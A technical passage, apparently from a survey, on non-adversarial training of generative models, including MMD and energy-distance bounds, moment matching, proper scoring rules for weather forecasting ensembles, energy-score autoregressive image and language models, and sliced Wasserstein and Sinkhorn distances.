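E[MMD²(p, p̂)] = (E[k(x, x)] − E[k(x, x′)])/n.

If k lies between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 1/n, so the expected MMD between a dataset and its source is at most 1/√n in any number of dimensions. Briol and colleagues point out that the corresponding rate for Wasserstein distance is about n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. The expected energy distance is E‖x − x′‖/n. Its kernel is unbounded, so theorems about bounded kernels don't apply directly, but *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) extends its concentration result for MMD to this case.

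What does this imply for the trained model? Let q̂ be the model closest to p̂ in MMD, and q* the one closest to p. By the triangle inequality,

MMD(q̂, p) ≤ MMD(q̂, p̂) + MMD(p̂, p) ≤ MMD(q*, p̂) + MMD(p̂, p) ≤ MMD(q*, p) + 2 MMD(p̂, p).

The expected excess over the best possible model is therefore at most 2/√n, or 0.02 for 10,000 examples. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier, 2019) proves this bound without any assumption on the model and extends it to dependent examples. The bound holds even for a generator that copies the training set, so it does not rule out copying.

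The bound treats the generator's distribution as known exactly. Dziugaite and colleagues studied networks trained on M fixed noise vectors, where the error also depends on how flexible the generator is. They measured this flexibility with the fat-shattering dimension, roughly the number of points at which the functions k(x, T(·)) can independently move up or down by ε. If this dimension grows like ε^(−s) as ε shrinks, the error in MMD² is of order M^(−1/2) for s below 2 and M^(−1/s) for s above 2. With s = 4, halving the error takes 16 times as many noise vectors.

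Briol and colleagues state a bound for fixed noise vectors without any such term. I don't think it can hold for every generator, because a flexible one could fit the data only at those M vectors, as in Sinn and Rawat's example.

Briol and colleagues also proved that the minimum-MMD estimator is consistent if the best parameter is unique and parameters that fit almost as well stay within a bounded region. The estimates are asymptotically normal, and when the model is correct, their limiting variance is at least as large as that of maximum likelihood.

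### Robustness and rare modes

Maximum likelihood can fail badly when the model is slightly wrong. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier recall an example by Birgé in which nearly all of the n observations are uniform between 0 and 0.1, but about two on average fall between 0.1 and 0.9. If the model is uniform between 0 and θ, maximum likelihood sets θ to the largest observation, so a couple of outliers ruin the fit however large n is. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier proved that if a model is fitted by minimizing MMD and a fraction ε of the data comes from some other distribution, the expected MMD between the fitted model and the uncontaminated distribution is at most 4ε + 2/√n.

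This robustness has made the estimator popular outside image generation. *MiniMMD* (2026) lists simulator-based inference, robust Bayesian inference and regression among its uses, and *Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (2025) applies it to incomplete data.

Robustness has a drawback for a generator, because a rare mode looks just like contamination. If the generator leaves out a mode that holds a fraction ε of the data and gets everything else right, MMD is ε times the distance between the missing mode and the rest. With a kernel between 0 and 1, MMD² is at most 2ε². Dropping a mode with 1% of the data therefore gives an MMD² of at most 0.0002, while the forward KL is infinite. The squared distance between a dataset and its own source can be up to 1/n, so with fewer than about 5,000 examples the missing mode's effect on MMD² may be smaller than the sampling error. Averaged over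 many training steps, the unbiased gradient still points towards the missing mode, but weakly.

### What a rate without dimension leaves out

The 1/√n rate describes error in MMD, but the MMD between two different distributions can be almost zero. One example is a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions and a copy with a different mean. With ℓ = 1, MMD² is below 3 × 10⁻²⁴ however far apart the means are, because two points drawn from the same distribution are about 14 apart and the kernel is close to zero for almost every pair. With ℓ = 10, a shift of one standard deviation gives an MMD² of 0.0036, which a few hundred examples can be enough to detect.

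Briol and colleagues derived the variance of the minimum-MMD estimate of a Gaussian mean. In 100 dimensions with unit variance, their formula gives the following values:

| Bandwidth | Variance relative to maximum likelihood |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.4 million |
| 1 | 406 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.005 |

The variance is inversely proportional to n, so the second column also gives the factor by which MMD needs more data. To keep this factor bounded as d grows, the bandwidth must grow at least as fast as d^(1/4). The median heuristic, a common default, sets ℓ² to half the median squared distance between data points, which gives about 10 here.

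An even larger bandwidth would do well in this table, but only because the mean is the sole unknown. As ℓ grows, the Gaussian kernel approaches 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2ℓ²), and MMD² approaches the squared difference in means divided by ℓ². The distance then depends only on the means, so it cannot detect whether the generator has collapsed to the mean.

The bandwidth also determines which samples receive a useful gradient. With ℓ = 1, the kernel's slope is 0.61 at distance 1 and 2 × 10⁻²¹ at distance 10. With ℓ = 10, it is 0.01 at distance 1 and 0.06 at distance 10. A sum of kernels with several bandwidths gives a useful slope over a wider range of distances. The energy distance has no bandwidth, and its kernel has a slope of 1 at every distance.

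But the energy distance loses sensitivity in high dimensions too. For the two Gaussians in 100 dimensions, a shift of one standard deviation gives an energy distance of 0.07, while typical distances between points are 14. A dataset of n examples has an expected energy distance of about 14/n from the distribution it was drawn from, so with fewer than 200 examples, an exact copy of the data scores worse than the shifted model. *Learning Implicit Generative Models with the Method of Learned Moments* (2018) suggests that MMD² probably also takes many samples to approximate accurately when the data have many dimensions.

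### Moment matching networks

Li, Swersky and Zemel (2015) independently trained generators with MMD in *Generative Moment Matching Networks*, published the same year as the work by Dziugaite and colleagues. Each update compared 1,000 real images with 1,000 generated ones, using a sum of Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. They minimised MMD itself instead of its square because the gradient of the square shrinks as the two distributions get close.

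They also trained a version on short codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The generator learned to produce codes, and the autoencoder's decoder turned them into images. GLANN later did much the same with IMLE. Both MMD papers reported Parzen window estimates of the log-likelihood, which can be set beside the earlier scores for GANs and IMLE:

| Method | MNIST | Toronto Faces |
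|---|---|---|
| MMD on pixels (Li and colleagues) | 147 | 2,085 |
| MMD on autoencoder codes (Li and colleagues) | 282 | 2,204 |
| MMD on pixels (Dziugaite and colleagues) | 315 | 2,283 |
| GAN | 225 | 2,057 |
| IMLE | 257 | 2,139 |

The models with the highest Parzen scores did not produce good images. Dziugaite and colleagues report that their generated digits had many artefacts and that their faces were easy to tell from real ones. They suggest that the scores were high because squared MMD is itself a squared difference between two kernel density estimates, so training on it is close to training on the Parzen score. IMLE's training loss gives it a similar advantage on this measure.

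### MMD-GAN brings the adversary back

If a fixed kernel on pixels is too weak, one can learn a better one. MMD-GAN passes real and generated images through a network h and trains h to make the MMD between the outputs as large as possible:

min_T max_h MMD²(h(x), h(T(z))).

The best critic still has a formula for any given h, but training h brings back the two-player game and its problems.

A small example shows one of them. Let every real example be 0 and every generated one θ, and let h only multiply its input by a number ψ. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the objective is 2 − 2exp(−ψ²θ²/2). Unless θ is exactly 0, the adversary can push this as close to 2 as it likes by increasing ψ, and the gradient with respect to θ then vanishes. This is the problem of the perfect discriminator again, with 2 in place of log 2. The adversary therefore needs constraints. Briol and colleagues describe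 the optimisation as delicate and credit later constraints on the objective with considerable empirical success. (They also use "MMD GAN" for networks with a fixed kernel, which have no adversary.)

### Inductive Moment Matching

*Inductive Moment Matching* (IMM; Zhou, Ermon and Song, 2025) keeps the kernel fixed and compares only distributions that are already close to each other. This avoids comparing the generator's output directly with the data early in training, when the two are far apart and MMD gives little guidance.

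IMM borrows its intermediate distributions from diffusion models. A real image x and noise ε are mixed as α_t x + σ_t ε, where t runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to jump from any noise level t to any lower level s in one step. Each training step does the following:

1. Mix images and noise at level t, and mix the same images and noise at a slightly lower level r.
2. Jump from t to s with the network, and from r to s with a frozen copy of it.
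3. Reduce the squared MMD between the two sets of outputs, times a weight w(s, t).

The loss is E[w(s, t) MMD²(q⁻_{s|r}, q_{s|t})], where q_{s|t} is the distribution of outputs after a jump from t to s, and the minus sign marks the frozen copy. A jump from s to s leaves the image unchanged, so the targets for the shortest jumps are real noised images. If the jumps from r are correct, training makes the slightly longer jumps from t correct, and so on up to the jump from pure noise to a clean image. Zhou and colleagues proved that the outputs converge to the right distribution in MMD, assuming unlimited data, unlimited capacity and an exact minimum at every stage. In practice, each stage is a single gradient step. A moment matching network is the special case with t = 1 and r = s = 0.

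The MMD estimate uses small groups of images that share the same noise levels. On ImageNet, groups of four gave the lowest FID for the same computation, while training collapsed with groups of one or two. A moment matching network uses groups of 1,000. IMM can probably use far smaller ones because both sets of outputs start from the same images and noise, so they are already similar. With groups of one and the kernel −‖x − y‖², IMM reduces to a consistency model, an earlier one-step relative of diffusion. It then has no repulsion between samples, and its kernel compares only means. Zhou and colleagues think that both may contribute to the instability of consistency models.

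On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, quality depends heavily on the number of steps:

| Steps | FID |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.05 |
| 2 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 2.51 |
| 8 | 1.99 |

With eight steps, IMM has a lower FID than the 2.27 that a diffusion model with nearly the same architecture reaches after 250 steps. These results all use guidance, which combines the network's outputs with and without the class label, so each step evaluates the network twice. On CIFAR-10, without labels, IMM has an FID of 3.20 with one step and 1.98 with two.

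IMM therefore shows that a fixed kernel can train a competitive image model from scratch without an adversary, but its one-step ImageNet result is weak. The GAN StyleGAN-XL has an FID of 2.30 in one pass. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.54 without a discriminator, using a training rule related to MMD. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that MMD was "never too weak, only badly estimated". It trains strong one-step generators with a fixed Gaussian kernel on features from pretrained networks, an approach that a later section examines.

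## Scoring rules when each input has one observed outcome

Kernel and energy distances compare a set of generated samples with a set of real ones. In forecasting, each input has only one real outcome. A weather model can generate fifty forecasts for tomorrow from this morning's conditions, but the archive will record only one outcome, and exactly the same conditions will not recur. The model therefore has to learn a distribution for every input from one draw per input. The same is true of translation when each sentence in the training data has a single reference translation.

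### Proper scoring rules

Meteorologists met this problem long before neural networks, because they wanted to grade forecasts that gave probabilities. A scoring rule S(P, y) gives the predicted distribution P a penalty when the outcome turns out to be y. (Some papers reverse the sign, so that higher is better.) The rule is proper if honesty minimises the average penalty. That is, when outcomes follow a distribution Q,

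E[S(Q, y)] ≤ E[S(P, y)] for every forecast P.

It is strictly proper if Q is the only forecast that reaches the minimum.

Some natural ways of grading forecasts fail this test. Suppose it rains on 70% of days like today, and we reward a forecaster with the probability they gave to what happened. Forecasting rain with probability r earns 0.3 + 0.4r on average, so the best strategy is to say rain is certain. In 1950 Brier proposed a rule equivalent to a reward of 2P(y) − Σ P(x)², where y is the observed outcome and the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. The average reward is then highest at r = 0.7. The logarithmic score, −log P(y), is also strictly proper, and minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation. But computing it requires the model's density at y, which an implicit model can't provide.

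### CRPS and the energy score

For a single number such as a temperature, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form requires only samples. If tomorrow's temperature will be 0 or 10 degrees with equal probability, a forecast that always says 5 has a CRPS of 5, and one that always says 0 averages 5 as well. The honest forecast gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 whichever temperature occurs.

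The energy score extends this to vectors:

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The first term pulls samples towards the outcome and the second pushes them apart.

The proof that CRPS is strictly proper takes a few lines. Let G be the true cumulative distribution function. At any z, 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 with probability G(z), so the average of (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² is

(F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z)).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the integral of the first is zero only when F = G. For vectors, we can use the fact that a vector's length is proportional to the average length of its projection onto a random direction. The energy score is therefore proportional to the CRPS of the projected forecast, averaged over all directions. A forecast that minimises it must have the right distribution in almost every direction, and this determines the whole joint distribution. (Both distributions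 need finite means.)

The expected energy score exceeds its minimum by half the energy distance between the forecast and the truth. The energy distance also includes the average distance between two real outcomes. One observed outcome isn't enough to estimate this term, but training can leave it out because it doesn't depend on the model. *Theoretical Analysis of Engression and Reverse Markov Engression* (2026) states that, for models with inputs, the excess loss is proportional to the energy distance at each input, averaged over inputs.

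This holds on average over unlimited data. If every input occurs only once, a flexible enough model can reach zero loss by reproducing the recorded outcomes. As with conditional IMLE, the model can learn a realistic spread only from similar inputs with different outcomes.

### Estimating the score from a few samples

With m samples x₁ to x_m for one input, an unbiased estimate of the energy score is

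(1/m) Σ ‖xⱼ − y‖ − 1/(2m(m − 1)) Σ ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs. Two samples are enough. In one dimension, forecasters call this the fair CRPS. The conventional CRPS of a set of samples divides by m² instead, which weakens the repulsion as it does in MMD. If the outcomes follow N(0, 1), the Gaussian that minimises the conventional version has a standard deviation of only 0.38 for two samples, 0.63 for four and 0.83 for ten.

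A best-of-many loss, such as that of conditional IMLE, counts only the nearest of several samples. *Accurate and Diverse Sampling of Sequences based on a "Best of Many" Sample Objective* (2018) used such an objective to predict pen strokes, movements filmed by a drone and sequences of weather images. Suppose a storm goes straight on 90% of the time and veers 10 km to the left or right 5% of the time each. If a forecast has to divide its probability among these three paths, the best share for each side is:

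| Samples per input | Best-of-many | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 5% |
| 4 | 16% | 5% |
| 10 | 27% | 5% |
| 100 | 33% | 5% |

In the best-of-many forecast with ten samples, more than half of all storms veer. Plain IMLE drifts towards equal shares in the same way when modes are separate. For continuous outcomes, this drift becomes the excessive spread that Thiede and Brahma described.

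The energy score has the same optimum for any number of samples m because its estimate is an average over pairs of samples. In one dimension, a pair's score is zero if the outcome lies between the two samples. Otherwise, it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer sample. Adding samples makes the average less noisy without changing its expected value.

### Comparison with conditional GANs

In *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021), Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues trained forecasting networks this way and compared them with GANs. The network takes recent observations and random noise and produces a possible future value. The loss sums the forecasts' scores at each time in a recorded series. Successive observations aren't independent, so the usual argument for averaging over a dataset doesn't apply directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues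 proved that the fitted parameters still converge to those with the best expected score if distant observations become nearly independent and the series settles into stable statistics, though they concede that these conditions are hard to verify.

The experiments used two simulated chaotic systems, Lorenz63 and Lorenz96, and a coarse-resolution global weather dataset with forecasts three days ahead. The calibration error measures the gap between the forecast intervals' stated coverage and how often they contain the true value. A 90% interval, for example, should contain it 90% of the time. For the GANs, the table uses the settings that best balanced calibration and accuracy. WGAN-GP is a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on the discriminator.

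| Calibration error (lower is better) | Lorenz63 | Lorenz96 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel, as a score | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Standard GAN | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The energy-score networks were also more accurate than these GANs on all three datasets, and they took much less tuning. On each chaotic system, tuning covered six learning rates for the energy-score networks, compared with 392 runs for the GAN and 1,568 for WGAN-GP. This is partly because a scoring rule can be computed on held-out data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. A GAN's generator loss can't be used this way because its value depends on the current discriminator.

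The standard GAN is clearly overconfident here, but WGAN-GP is close to scoring-rule training on the weather data. On Lorenz96, WGAN-GP is better calibrated than the model trained with the Gaussian-kernel score, so training with a proper score doesn't guarantee good calibration in practice. Both GANs are also years older than R3GAN, which is more stable.

### Engression

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) applies the energy score to ordinary regression. Its model g(x, ε) takes an input x and random noise ε, and is trained to minimise the energy score using the same formula. Without the repulsion term, the model would ignore the noise and predict the median.

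Shen and Meinshausen were mainly interested in predicting beyond the range of the training inputs. Suppose the outcome is Y = g(X + η), where g is increasing and the noise η lies between −1 and 1. If the training inputs stop at 2, the largest outcomes for inputs near 2 are close to g(3), so they contain information about g beyond the training range. A method that fits only the median at each input doesn't use this information. Shen and Meinshausen proved that, under suitable conditions, fitting the whole distribution determines g beyond the training range. This fails if the noise is added after g is applied, as in Y = g(X) + η, unless the allowed functions are already determined by their values within the range, as straight lines are.

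In a test on air pollution data, models were trained on the lowest quarter of one pollutant's readings, then used to predict another pollutant at higher readings of the first. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance past the training boundary and varied little between runs, while ordinary regression with the same networks gave widely scattered predictions. Training with MMD or KL divergence gave comparable results in other experiments, so the benefit seems to come from fitting a distribution rather than from the energy score in particular.

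### Weather forecasting

A weather model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible futures, which blurs storms and other small features. Forecasters therefore want an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same period. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained a 229-million-parameter network to produce each ensemble member from its own random noise. The network predicts six hours ahead, then uses its own output as input for the next six. They used two members at a time to train the version with a 30 km grid, and four to train a coarser version.

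The fair CRPS is a weak score for an ensemble this small because, if every member but one equals the observation, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. Lang and colleagues therefore used an "almost fair" CRPS, a mixture of 95% fair and 5% conventional. The mixture favors a slightly too narrow distribution. With two members and outcomes from N(0, 1), the best Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.95 instead of 1.

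Over eight months of 2024, the model's 50-member ensemble beat the centre's physics-based ensemble on most variables, typically by 5–20% in the upper air. It was worse high in the atmosphere, where the loss gave little weight to errors. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the spread of the members should match the typical error of their mean, but outside the tropics the spread was too large for several variables. Lang and colleagues attributed this to the perturbed starting conditions, which they took from the physics-based system.

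*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's functional generative network, FGN, which also trains on the fair CRPS with two samples. FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast, DeepMind's earlier diffusion model, on 99.9% of combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time, by 6.5% on average. Its spread was close to its error at every forecast time. It produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast because it needs only one pass per step.

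FGN combines four separately trained networks of 180 million parameters each, while GenCast has 57 million in total, so the two models differ in more than their loss. But a single smaller network without the later stages of training also beat GenCast on almost every measure. This is strong evidence that a one-pass generator can learn a realistic spread of outcomes without a discriminator, at least when each input narrows down the possibilities and there are many similar inputs.

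### Dependence between variables

Both weather models compute the CRPS separately for each variable at each location and average the results. This average can't detect whether the locations vary together. Suppose two neighbouring towns are each 1 degree above or below normal with equal probability, and always agree. The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts that are all correct for each town on its own:

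| Forecast | CRPS added over towns | Energy score | CRPS of the two towns' sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns always agree | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Towns are independent | 1 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Towns always disagree | 1 | 1.29 | 2 |

In the proof above, adding the CRPS over towns checks only the two coordinate directions, while the energy score checks every direction. But the energy score can be insensitive to forecast errors. If two variables follow N(0, 1) with a correlation of 0.5, a forecast that treats them as independent understates the variance of their sum by a third, but raises the expected energy score by only 0.9%. Making both standard deviations 20% too small raises it by 1.1%. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) recounts how a simulation by Pinson and Tastu with two normal variables made forecasters wary of the energy score for this reason. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the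 Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) measures a score's sensitivity by shuffling the ensemble members separately at each weather station, which destroys the dependence between stations but leaves each station's own forecast unchanged.

The variogram score targets dependence directly by comparing predicted and observed differences between pairs of locations. However, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) points out, it doesn't change when an error shifts all locations equally. Adding it to a strictly proper score fixes this in theory, but Pacchiardi and colleagues got no better calibration from adding it to the energy score. Adding energy scores for small patches of the map did help, lowering the calibration error on weather data from 0.086 to 0.055. They measured calibration one location at a time, though, so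 this doesn't show that the dependence improved.

FGN nevertheless predicts dependence well. Alet and colleagues averaged its forecasts over regions of different sizes, a test that requires nearby locations to vary together correctly, and its CRPS was 8.7% lower than GenCast's. Its cyclone tracks three to five days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's with one day less lead time. Alet and colleagues suggest that the architecture explains these results. Each forecast step has 87 million output values, and all their randomness comes from 32 random numbers that affect every location through shared weights. In the two-town example, a network with one random sign could make the towns agree or disagree without changing the loss, but if both towns use the same weights and have similar weather, agreement is the simpler function to learn. Alet and colleagues call this explanation speculative.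 Some humidity forecasts also show a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh, perhaps because the noise has too few dimensions.

Others have changed the loss. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained on CRPS tend to have too little fine-scale variation, so it adds a CRPS term for the strength of waves of different lengths across the globe. A wave's strength depends on many locations at once, much like the sum of the two towns. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) adds a similar term to a regional model with a 2.5 km grid. The climate model in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (November 2026) also trains with two members, but applies the energy score to the strength and position of each wave. Its developers found they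 no longer needed the almost fair CRPS, because the wave term still constrains the forecast when one location is exactly right. These terms score each wave separately, so they can still miss dependence between waves.

### Images and text, one piece at a time

Autoregressive models avoid much of the problem. If the score for each piece, given the pieces before it, is strictly proper, then the total score for the whole sequence is also strictly proper. The model represents dependence between pieces by conditioning each piece on the earlier ones.

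*Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (Shao, Meng and Zhou, 2025) applies this to images. An autoencoder turns each image into a grid of short vectors. A large network summarises the vectors generated so far, and a small generator turns this summary and 64 random numbers into a new vector in one pass. Training uses the energy score, estimated from two generated vectors and the one real vector at each position. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the largest model has an FID of 1.97 and a recall of 0.59, against 2.30 and 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL. A similar model that generates each vector by diffusion reaches an FID of 1.55, but takes nearly ten times as long to generate images of comparable quality.

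The model builds each image in 64 steps rather than in one pass. Its best FID doesn't come from the most faithful distribution, because it depends on departures from the proper score. Shao and colleagues slightly weakened the repulsion late in training, reduced the effect of the noise when sampling, and used guidance. Without guidance, the FID is 3.16.

They also tested whether strict propriety matters by raising the distances in the energy score to different powers. The score is strictly proper for powers between 0 and 2, but at exactly 2 it depends only on the forecast's mean. In a smaller model, a power of 1.75 gave an FID of 4.32 and a power of 2 gave 188. Powers below 1 also failed, although the score is still strictly proper there, because the samples are almost identical at the start of training, which makes the gradient of the repulsion term explode.

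In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the same approach generates text. Ordinary language models produce one token at a time, a word or part of a word. This model, CALM, compresses four tokens into one vector and predicts the next vector in a single pass, training on the energy score with eight samples. The researchers couldn't compare it with ordinary models by likelihood, so they used Brier's rule, which two samples are enough to estimate. The reward is 1 for each sample that matches the real text, minus 1 if the samples match each other. Their measure, BrierLM, combines this over sequences of one to four tokens:

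| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | Compute per generated token (10⁸ operations) | BrierLM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Ordinary, medium | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Ordinary, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM, medium | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM, large | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
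| CALM, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

By interpolation between the ordinary models, one trained with as much compute as the largest CALM would score about 8.4, so the gain in training is small. The saving in generation is larger, since an ordinary model with a score of 8.53 would need about 13 units per token instead of 9.4. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards.

CALM saves compute by handling four tokens at once, not by using the energy score. With one token per vector, it needed more compute than an ordinary model and scored lower. But the energy score compared well with other ways of predicting a continuous vector. When Shao and colleagues replaced the one-pass generator with diffusion and flow models that took 100 steps, both had lower BrierLM scores.

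## Transport distances without a critic network

Kernel distances compare every generated sample with every real one. A transport distance pairs them off instead, using up everything on both sides. The Wasserstein distance between the data p and the model q is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other:

W₁(p, q) = min E‖x − y‖.

The minimum is over all transport plans, which are the joint distributions of x and y where x on its own follows p and y on its own follows q. Replacing the distance with its square gives W₂².

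W₁ is also an integral probability metric whose critics are all functions with slope at most 1. A Wasserstein GAN trains a network to approximate the best of these critics. Computing a transport plan directly from samples makes this network unnecessary.

### Every sample has to be used

With data 0 and 10 and samples 0.5, 1, 9 and 30, the sample at 30 has no effect on the IMLE loss, but a transport plan must match it to data. Each data point holds half of the probability and each sample a quarter, so each data point must receive the probability of two samples. The plan with the smallest average distance sends 0.5 and 1 to 0, and 9 and 30 to 10. That distance is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 20)/4 ≈ 5.6, and gradient descent reduces it by moving the sample at 30 towards 10.

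| Samples | W₁ |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 9, 10 | 0.6 |
| 0.5, 1, 9, 30 | 5.6 |
| 0.5, 1, 9, 3,000 | 748 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |

Collapse is also penalized, because half of the probability at 0 has to move to 10. But one stray sample at 30 is now penalized more than losing half of the data, whereas the energy distance penalizes the collapse more.

The distance also depends on the proportion of samples at each point. If a share p₁ of the data is at 0 and the rest at 10, and the generator places a share q₁ of its samples at 0 and the rest at 10, then W₁ = 10|p₁ − q₁|.

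### Sorting and random projections

For n real and n generated points, some optimal transport plan always pairs them one to one. Deshpande, Zhang and Schwing (2018), in *Generative Modeling using the Sliced Wasserstein Distance*, found the general solvers for this problem too slow to run inside a training loop. In one dimension, though, the problem can be solved by sorting both sets and pairing the points in order. This minimizes the total squared distance because, if x₁ < x₂ and y₁ < y₂, pairing x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁ instead would increase it by 2(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁).

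Images have many dimensions, so Deshpande and colleagues project them onto random lines. Each training step does the following:

1. Draw n real images and generate n samples.
2. Draw a set of random directions, each a vector ω of length 1.
3. For each direction, compute ω · x for every image, sort the real and generated values separately, pair them in order and average the squared differences.
4. Average over the directions and take a gradient step on the generator's weights.

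The average over all directions is the squared sliced Wasserstein distance. It is zero only when p = q, for the same reason that the energy score is strictly proper.

To test stability, Deshpande and colleagues trained four generators on MNIST with identical settings: a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with and without batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal values). Only the sliced distance gave meaningful digits with all four. A Wasserstein GAN failed with one of them, and a standard GAN collapsed towards the digit 1. With the sliced distance, batches of 128 images were enough for good digits. A generator update using 10,000 directions and batches of 256 took 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.13 for the Wasserstein GAN, which also needs several critic updates for each generator update. The researchers did not tune the settings for each method, so the experiment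 compares robustness rather than the best achievable images.

Random directions become less informative as the dimension grows. If two standard normal distributions in 100 dimensions differ by a shift of length 1, W₂² is 1, but the squared sliced distance is 0.01. Between two batches of 100 samples from the same distribution, the squared sliced distance is at least 0.02 on average. Deshpande and colleagues therefore brought back a discriminator for CIFAR-10, bedrooms and faces, and applied the sliced distance to its internal features. *Highly Data Parallelizable Estimation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) still tests its new estimators in GANs of this kind.

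### Sinkhorn divergence

Genevay, Peyré and Cuturi (2017), in *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences*, keep all the dimensions and smooth the plan instead. For a cost c(x, y), such as the distance between two images, they choose the plan that minimises

E[c(x, y)] + ε KL(plan ‖ independent pairing),

where independent pairing draws x and y separately. With a small ε, each sample sends nearly all its probability to one or a few data points. With a large ε, it spreads its probability almost evenly over all of them. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the plan for n samples and n data points:

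1. Compute the cost cᵢⱼ between sample i and data point j, and set Kᵢⱼ = exp(−cᵢⱼ/ε).
2. Start with bⱼ = 1 for every data point.
3. Set aᵢ = 1/(n Σⱼ Kᵢⱼbⱼ), so that sample i sends out exactly 1/n of the probability.
4. Set bⱼ = 1/(n Σᵢ Kᵢⱼaᵢ), so that data point j receives exactly 1/n.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, since each slightly upsets the other, until L rounds are complete.

The plan moves mass aᵢKᵢⱼbⱼ from sample i to data point j, and its transport cost is C = Σ aᵢKᵢⱼbⱼcᵢⱼ. Every step is ordinary arithmetic, so automatic differentiation through all L rounds gives the generator's gradient.

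On its own, C favours a generator with too little spread. With a very large ε, squared distance as the cost, and data at 0 and 10, a generator that always outputs 5 has a cost of 25, while a perfect one has a cost of 50. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting the cost of matching each distribution with itself:

S(p, q) = 2C(p, q) − C(p, p) − C(q, q).

(Some papers halve this expression or include the smoothing penalty in C.) For data at 0 and 10, samples at 1 and 9, and ordinary distance as the cost, it gives:

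| ε | Share of the sample at 1 sent to 0 | S |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 2 |
| 8 | 73% | 1.92 |
| 100 | 52% | 1.09 |
| Very large | 50% | 1 |

The first value is twice W₁ and the last is the energy distance. In general, Genevay and colleagues proved that S goes from twice the transport cost to the squared MMD with kernel −c as ε goes from zero to infinity. If c is the squared distance, that MMD compares only the means, so a large ε is a poor choice.

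Their first image experiment trained a small network on MNIST with squared pixel distance and no critic. Ten rounds with ε = 1 gave digits similar to those from 100 rounds with ε = 0.1. Batches of 200 worked well, while batches of ten gave poor results. On CIFAR-10, pixel distance produced blurs of similar images, so Genevay and colleagues trained a second network adversarially to supply the features for the cost. They measured the inception score, an older measure that rewards varied images that a classifier can label confidently:

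| Loss | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Sinkhorn, ε = 10 | 3.11 ± 0.03 |
| Sinkhorn, ε = 100 | 3.09 ± 0.04 |
| Sinkhorn, ε = 1,000 | 4.14 ± 0.06 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 4.04 ± 0.07 |

The largest ε, which is furthest from true transport, works best, but its lead over MMD is only about the size of the uncertainty. Genevay and colleagues suggest that smaller values may have done worse because the algorithm didn't converge in the rounds allowed, or because the batches were too small.

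### Error from finite samples

The batch size matters because the distance between two batches can be far from the distance between the distributions they came from. Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*, compared transport, Sinkhorn and MMD. The table adds the sliced distance:

| Distance | Operations for n points | Order of the sampling error in d dimensions |
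|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | n³ log n | n^(−1/d) |
| Sinkhorn | n² per round | n^(−1/2), times a factor that grows as ε shrinks |
| MMD (squared) | n² | n^(−1/2) |
| Sliced Wasserstein | n log n per direction, after projection | about n^(−1/2) on image data |

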